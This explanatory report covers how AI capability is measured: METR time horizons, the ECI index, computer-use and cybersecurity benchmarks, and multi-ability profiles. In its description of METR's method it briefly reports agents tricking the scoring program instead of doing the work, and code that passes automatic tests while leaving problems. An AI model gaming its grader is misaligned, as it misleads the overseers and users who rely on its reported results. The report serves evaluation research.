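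If later models absorb the features, the index is mostly just showing the gain a generation early, and the long-run trend stays about right. If the features reveal ability the models already had, Astra's higher score is the better estimate, but Sol's score is too low, and the index exaggerates the progress between them until someone retests Sol with the same features. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately, so an index maker can at least compare models using the same harness.

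## Progress on long and complex tasks

It is hard to tell how large a job a model could take on from a score of 62.7% on a set of puzzle games. METR's time horizon measures this in hours, because METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The ECI has no outside unit like hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe this as a trade-off, since the ECI can combine many benchmarks but its points are harder to interpret.

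### From human working time to a success curve

The version of METR's test suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to finish as quickly as they could, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically had about four attempts. METR discards the failures and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, if the successful attempts took one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

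An agent then makes six independent runs at each task, and a program scores them. METR staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left-hand side, the log odds, is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. More able models have a higher α, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log odds are 0, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

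Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, a 77% chance. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. An 80% chance requires log odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. The 80% horizon is about one-fifth of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β would widen the gap.

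The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

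METR also treats a task as long only if it can't easily be split into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### Why small gains add up over many steps

When METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps. One reason is that the chance of success falls with each added step. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^n.

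| Success per step | Steps at which the odds are even | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% | 8% |
| 99.75% | 277 | 78% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 61% |

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can take before its chance of success falls to 50%. Improving from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step multiplies the success rate on a 500-step task by about twelve, although the same gain would look like noise near the maximum score on a benchmark of single steps.

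This arithmetic also connects the time horizon to a single scale of general capability. On the logistic curve behind the ECI, once a model scores near the top of a benchmark, each further gain of a fixed size in capability roughly halves its errors. With a slope of 4, going from 99% to 99.5% takes about 0.17 units, less than a third of the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A series of models that gained 0.17 units every few months would double the length of the tasks it could complete in the same time. Steady progress in one general ability could therefore produce exponential growth in task length, without any training aimed at longer tasks.

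Developers can also work directly on the length of tasks a model can complete. The calculation assumes that any error makes the task fail, but an agent that catches and repairs half of its errors effectively has half the error rate. Training can strengthen the habit of checking one's own work, as it did in Mehta and colleagues' programming experiment. So we can't tell from a rising horizon alone whether a model has become more able in general or has learned to work more carefully on one kind of task.

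### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how agents fail, in which they have the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

p = 2^(−t / H)

The model's only parameter is H, the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is always log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32, times H. If H is four hours, the 80% horizon is 77 minutes, compared with 48 minutes in the logistic example.

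| Length of task | Logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 64 hours | 8% | Under 0.01% |

The predictions differ most for tasks well beyond the horizon. Under the logistic curve, letting an agent try a 16-hour task several times and keeping a good result could be worthwhile. With a constant failure rate, the agent would succeed about once in 16 attempts.

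The published horizons fit a constant failure rate poorly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The ratio between them is about 14, while under Ord's model it should be 3.1. GPT-4's ratio was about six. The Opus 4.6 estimates were very uncertain, and METR has since revised them, but only a large error could explain a difference of that size.

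Ord could still be right about individual tasks, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but higher on some tasks than others. On half of all tasks it has a 50% chance of working for one hour without failing, and on the other half it has a 50% chance of working for 16 hours without failing. Its average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. These averages are close to the logistic column, although every task follows Ord's rule.

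Both curves give much shorter task lengths for work that has to be dependable. A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take about three and a half minutes under the constant rate, and just over one minute under the logistic curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

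### The measured trend

The table gives 50% horizons on the suite of 228 tasks. The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. The sixth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
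| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its fit, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so the horizons listed for the newer models may be somewhat too long.

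In January, METR calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. One-year forecasts based on this trend can therefore differ nearly fivefold, depending on how much history they include.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, compared with 131 on the new suite. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the test software adds more noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes when METR ran the older tasks on a second evaluation platform.

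Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, but she considers her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, is more cautious. He argues that because the estimate has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, the apparent speed-up could be real or a statistical artefact.

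The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 nearly saturated the suite, which has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### How solid the human times are

Any error in the human times carries over to the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks, where only 5 of 31 times are based on people's recorded times. According to the blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, human testers failed a task if they ran out of time after eight hours. Direct measurement therefore stops at about the length where the newest models' horizons begin.

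In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

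The growth rate is more reliable because some errors cancel. If every recorded human time is twice the true time, every model's horizon is also twice what it should be, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. If the true time rose only eightfold for every tenfold rise in the recorded time, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 145 days instead of 131. ErnestScribbler could not test one error of this kind. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

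In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls using human time to measure difficulty a flawed premise, although he praises the care that went into the tasks. One task, which the dataset lists at 23 hours and 37 minutes of human time, requires a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones. Its specification is 3,000 words long and full of special cases. A model can read it in seconds, so a good part of the human time might have little to do with how hard the task is for AI.

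Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis partly answers the objection. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and they let difficulty rise with the time humans need along a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one.

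Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so some of the growth between them was in this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result means that each doubling need not reflect the same gain in ability. The pace of underlying progress could therefore change while the doubling time stays constant.

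### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, so that people and agents who have never seen the project can attempt them on equal terms. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

Real work also differs from the benchmark tasks in other ways, which METR itself listed and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program must be able to score every answer, which favours tasks that leave little to judgement. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few impose important resource limits or penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises the human sample as small and biased. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers.

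METR's own findings support part of this criticism. In its original experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did much worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent may write code that passes every automatic test but still leaves a person with a lot to fix.

AI systems can perform worse on messy tasks and still improve on them just as quickly. If messiness always made the horizon ten times shorter, the horizon for messy tasks would double just as fast but lag by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. METR found roughly this pattern in fields outside software, where horizons started at different levels but grew along similar exponential trends. Witkin's conclusion would be much stronger if the lag on messy tasks were growing.

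In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

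There are signs of progress on judgement too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would use. Two ratings a year apart also can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

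### Long tasks at work

AI companies can also look at the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at least doubled in both groups within seven months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion by estimating the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam had earlier judged OpenAI's horizon to be flat in 2026. With newer data, he finds some growth from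 June to October, but far less than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's success rates and Naam's reading of them are compatible. We can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points per month make this a very rough estimate, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below the lengths in the table. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since his figure includes an adjustment.)

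Some requests fail whatever their length, which is one possible reason for the difference. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, as before, but one request in ten is impossible because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. The 50% horizon falls from 4 hours to 3.1, while the 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 22. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for 80% success. A low 80% horizon may therefore reflect poor instructions or unreliable tools as well as the model's limits. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, and he argues that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

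Some of the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's also comes from how people estimate human time. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. But he puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, measured against horizons he extrapolates from capability scores. If those extrapolations are right, a factor of three or four remains even if specialists are ten times faster.

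Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. This range of 54 percentage points is about five times the difference between the two length groups in October. Success rates also varied across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Length could still explain some of this variation, because checking on a training run may take less time than launching one.

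Success rates in records from real work, unlike those on fixed tests, depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder problems, and the success rate will then understate progress. Researchers may also stop delegating tasks that agents do badly, which would make the success rate overstate progress.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models the same real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the ECI, a general capability index. A pass mark doesn't measure how close each model came, and a model could improve a good deal without reaching it. But even the highest ECI score was not enough reason for an employer to hand over a whole job.

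## Where progress differs between kinds of task

Most of METR's time-horizon tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model's abilities are usually more uneven across tasks than a person's (researchers call this jaggedness), so a 12-hour horizon on these tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates horizons in other fields from nine benchmarks and from records of Tesla cars driving themselves.

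### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for this comparison. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. Some benchmarks have published results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, which let METR estimate both the horizon and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Others have only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted score matched the model's actual score.

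Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people one, four and 16 minutes. A model with a four-minute horizon should succeed on 77%, 50% and 23% of these tasks, respectively, so an overall score of 50% implies a four-minute horizon. A score of 90% implies a horizon of about 77 minutes, almost five times as long as the longest task. If the true β were 1.2, a 90% score would imply a horizon of 29 minutes.

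METR found that the shortcut overstated the rate of progress on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because success there falls more steeply with task length than the assumed β of 0.6 implies. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

Some of the human times are rough guesses. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memory of practising for job interviews.

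| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated from driver interventions | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The software trend was therefore typical of work that is mainly reading, reasoning and writing. Time horizons for computer use, in which a model operates a screen or website as a person would, were far shorter but growing at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling.

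Either one general ability or similar investment in separate abilities could produce this pattern.

Self-driving is different because its horizon also grew more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and assumed a constant chance of failure, as in Ord's model. If drivers take over once an hour on average, the horizon is 60 × ln 2, or 42 minutes. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

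Drivers may use Tesla's system only where they expect it to work well, which would bias the estimate. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's software is separate from the language models in the other rows, so its slow progress is evidence that AI systems improve at different rates, but not that any one model is uneven across tasks.

### When human time doesn't measure difficulty

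A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On the video benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The decline is so slight that extending it would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, a number that would mean little.

METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, because each question still depends on a few moments. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts made no clear difference either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant correlation with what the client paid. Nguyen and Fithian caution that human time may not be the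 best measure of a task's difficulty in robotics.

Even where a horizon is meaningful, an hour in one field may not be equivalent to an hour in another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) warns that the fitted values depend on the choice of human baseline and the type of task. The growth rates are also uncertain. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning and found doubling times from 246 to 387 days across categories, but some categories contain few benchmarks.

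METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample favours that result. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train for them, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR notes that the sample mostly leaves out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

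### Computer use in 2026

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cited METR's 40-to-100-fold gap in November 2026, although the underlying scores date from early 2025. Computer use has improved much since then. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, lists 43.9% for the best general model in July 2025 and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, though the newer model was allowed up to 100 steps per task and the older one only 50. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study.

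These tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. Epoch AI gives the example of adding page numbers to a document. It also warns that results from different times are hard to compare because the benchmark changes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a guide, gather evidence from emails and bank records, respond to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older benchmark but completed 20.6% of the new tasks. With partial credit, it scored 54.8% on them.

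On a very rough estimate, computer-use horizons have grown about as fast as software horizons since 2025 without catching up, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The estimate uses METR's shortcut of treating every task as having its benchmark's median length. This gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 13 minutes on the older computer-use benchmark and 20 minutes on the newer one. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which is 35 to 55 times longer. Opus 4.8 is newer, so its own gap is probably somewhat wider.

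Results on the same benchmark also give reasons to distrust a time horizon for computer use. Success fell with task length: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

One difficulty is a pop-up window that keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partly to computer use. The percentages imply that there were only nine of these shorter tasks, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

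Newer models do better, but it is hard to tell by how much. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks, while Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists 31.4% for a Snorkel run of the same model. The benchmark's August release changed some tasks and their grading, so neither figure is strictly comparable with the 20.6% from June.

Headline scores can also mislead because many include partial credit. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Steel.dev identifies that score as including partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in the same run, for which Anthropic modified some tasks and grading.

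### Cybersecurity and indexes for single fields

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose partly because some testers had used an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability.

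The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses time horizons to track AI progress in cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

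AISI doesn't know whether those two models mark a new, faster trend. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the suite, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more, can no longer measure them precisely. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so its results understate what the models can do with more tokens.

Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity is evidence of a task-specific gain only if its lead in general capability was smaller. Epoch AI measured the cybersecurity lead against the cyber trend, not against the model's place on the general ECI. METR's software tasks allow a partial comparison. AISI calculates that the 80% horizon on those tasks doubles every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every four months with it. Including the model barely changed the software trend, which suggests its jump was larger in cybersecurity.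 But METR's suite was also close to its limit, so a larger lead in software might not have shown up.

Progress was uneven within cybersecurity too. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability in software from building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits, but its advantage in finding vulnerabilities is less certain. Companies that used it reported many more vulnerabilities, but they also spent much more on looking for them. In the heavily checked code library curl, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

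AISI separately tests whether models can complete long attacks. It reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defenders, and the attacker already had initial access.

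A model can be closer to the leading models on short cyber tasks than on long ones. AISI found that one model with openly available weights performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks. AISI estimated that it trailed the leading models by four to seven months, depending on the type of task.

### Four abilities instead of one

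Comparing models with people shows larger differences than comparing models with one another. Graduates in science and engineering score about 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from outside the relevant field score about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

A single scale can't represent both results. Suppose a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, below the graduates, and 80% on GPQA Diamond, above them. In the ECI, the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, so whichever is more capable, the model or the graduates, should score higher on both tests. This is true whatever difficulty and slope each benchmark is given.

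The researchers behind the four-axis extension of the ECI, published in September 2026, describe a model that corresponds to this formula:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is the weight of that ability on the benchmark, and d is the difficulty. As before, σ is the logistic function.

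In an invented example with two abilities, puzzle-solving and science, a puzzle benchmark has a weight of 2 on puzzle-solving and 0.2 on science, and these weights are reversed for a science benchmark. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 1, and guessing scores 25% on the science benchmark and 0% on the puzzle benchmark. A person with abilities of 2 in puzzle-solving and −1 in science scores 94% on the puzzle benchmark and 30% on the science benchmark, while a model with abilities of 0 and 2 scores 35% and 96%.

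The researchers included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, in the same fit as the AI models. They named each of the four axes after seeing which benchmarks depended on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average adults, below experts |
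| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Untested on current models |

The science tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, which favours models, so the result doesn't imply that models are better scientists than people. On one chemistry test, experts with a relevant PhD scored 43%, against 81% for the best model.

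To test whether the extra abilities helped, the researchers estimated how well each version predicted a score when fitted to all the other scores. They summed the log probability densities that each version assigned to the real scores, so a higher total means better predictions. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the single-axis version's (standard error 33) and about 191 higher than a three-axis version's (standard error 14).

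That is strong evidence against using one axis for people and models together. It is weaker evidence about models alone, because the data include the human scores that a single axis fits worst. The totals also don't convert into percentage points, so a user can't tell from them how much closer a typical prediction would be.

### How much the four axes depend on assumptions

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, which is about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, different sets of axes fit almost equally well. When the researchers added no further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets.

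They therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. These requirements alone did not determine the axes, so they also made the fit favour improvement from one release to the next within a family of models, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, all the runs agreed on the axes. Removing both lowered the prediction total by only about 107, so most of the gain over the single axis came from the extra abilities.

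But the assumptions affect the comparison with people. None of the expert groups has scores on the three benchmarks that best define fluid intelligence, so the finding that experts still lead there depends partly on the requirement that they be at least as good as generalists. That requirement may be reasonable, but a chemist's training may not help with abstract puzzles.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly by ranking them lower on agentic capabilities. In those runs, the best models were close to passing every human group on agentic capabilities but were still below average adults on fluid intelligence. These four runs fit the scores as well as the other six. Human results on agentic benchmarks are especially scarce, so more human testing would probably help more than another change to the statistics.

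### Profiles built from the demands of each task

Another approach is to choose the abilities in advance. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, defines 18, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a scale that describes how much of it a question requires, and annotators can use these scales to rate every question. The researchers then plot how a model's success changes as each demand rises, and these curves make up the model's profile.

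The researchers use the profile to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. They measure the accuracy of these predictions with the AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 15 models, the average was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar ones. The method therefore works almost as well on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a single benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model will fail.

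Researchers can also use the scales to check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with the demands of their questions. On the team's measure of how well the two matched, no benchmark scored above 40%, and nine scored zero. A supposed reasoning test may rank models in the same order as a knowledge test partly because its questions also require knowledge.

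One of the 18 scales, called Volume, rates how long a task would take a person, much like METR's time horizon. The ADeLe Team found that Volume predicted success well, but adding the other scales improved the predictions substantially. The 15 models date from early 2025 at the latest, so these results don't show how well the method works for today's agents.

The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. But the two claims are compatible if they concern different comparisons. Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, while jaggedness is unevenness compared with people. If every model is 60 points better at chemistry questions than at moving pop-ups, one factor could explain all the differences between models, and each would still be very uneven by human standards. The team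 itself makes the related point that an ability shared by every model in a sample can't appear as a factor.

### What a profile gains and costs

A profile is most useful when two models have similar totals. In the original tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%. On tasks that required visual precision, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%. On tasks where the agent had to know when to ask the user, Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1%. An employer choosing a model for technical drawing might therefore reasonably prefer GPT-5.5. But only six of the 108 tasks required knowing when to ask the user, and scores for smaller categories are noisier.

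The ECI requires four scores, so estimating four abilities from them would leave about one score per ability. ADeLe avoids this problem by using results on individual questions, but someone has to rate those questions, and many benchmarks don't publish results for each question.

Choosing the abilities in advance also requires judgement, since another group of experts might divide them differently. The ADeLe Team reports that the choice matters little if researchers then test which scales predict success. Fixed scales have an advantage for tracking progress, because adding new models doesn't change what a given level means, whereas it can change what an ECI score means.

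A profile gives no overall ranking of two models unless one is at least as good as the other on every ability. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, as Artificial Analysis does when it sets weights for different professions. A forecaster would also have to follow 18 trends instead of one.

The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 combines both approaches. It divides human cognition into ten domains. According to the ADeLe Team, it takes its categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the main framework psychologists use for human abilities, and calculates a percentage from them. The domain scores form a profile of each model, and the percentage makes models easy to compare.

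An overall percentage can hide a missing ability. If ten domains count equally, a model with full marks in nine and zero in long-term memory gets 90%, the same as a model that scores 90% in all ten. The first model could be useless for a job that requires remembering a client's instructions from last month.

The four-axis model has a similar limitation, because a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

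## Whether progress on the single scale is steady or speeding up

Measuring the overall speed of progress requires combining many abilities into a single index. Analysts can plot the best ECI score at each date and check whether the line is straight or bends upwards. The answer depends partly on the units, because progress across the same series of models can look steady when measured in index points but seem to speed up sharply when measured in hours of work.

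### From index points to hours

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its capability scale into METR's time horizons. The researchers fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. The result, in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

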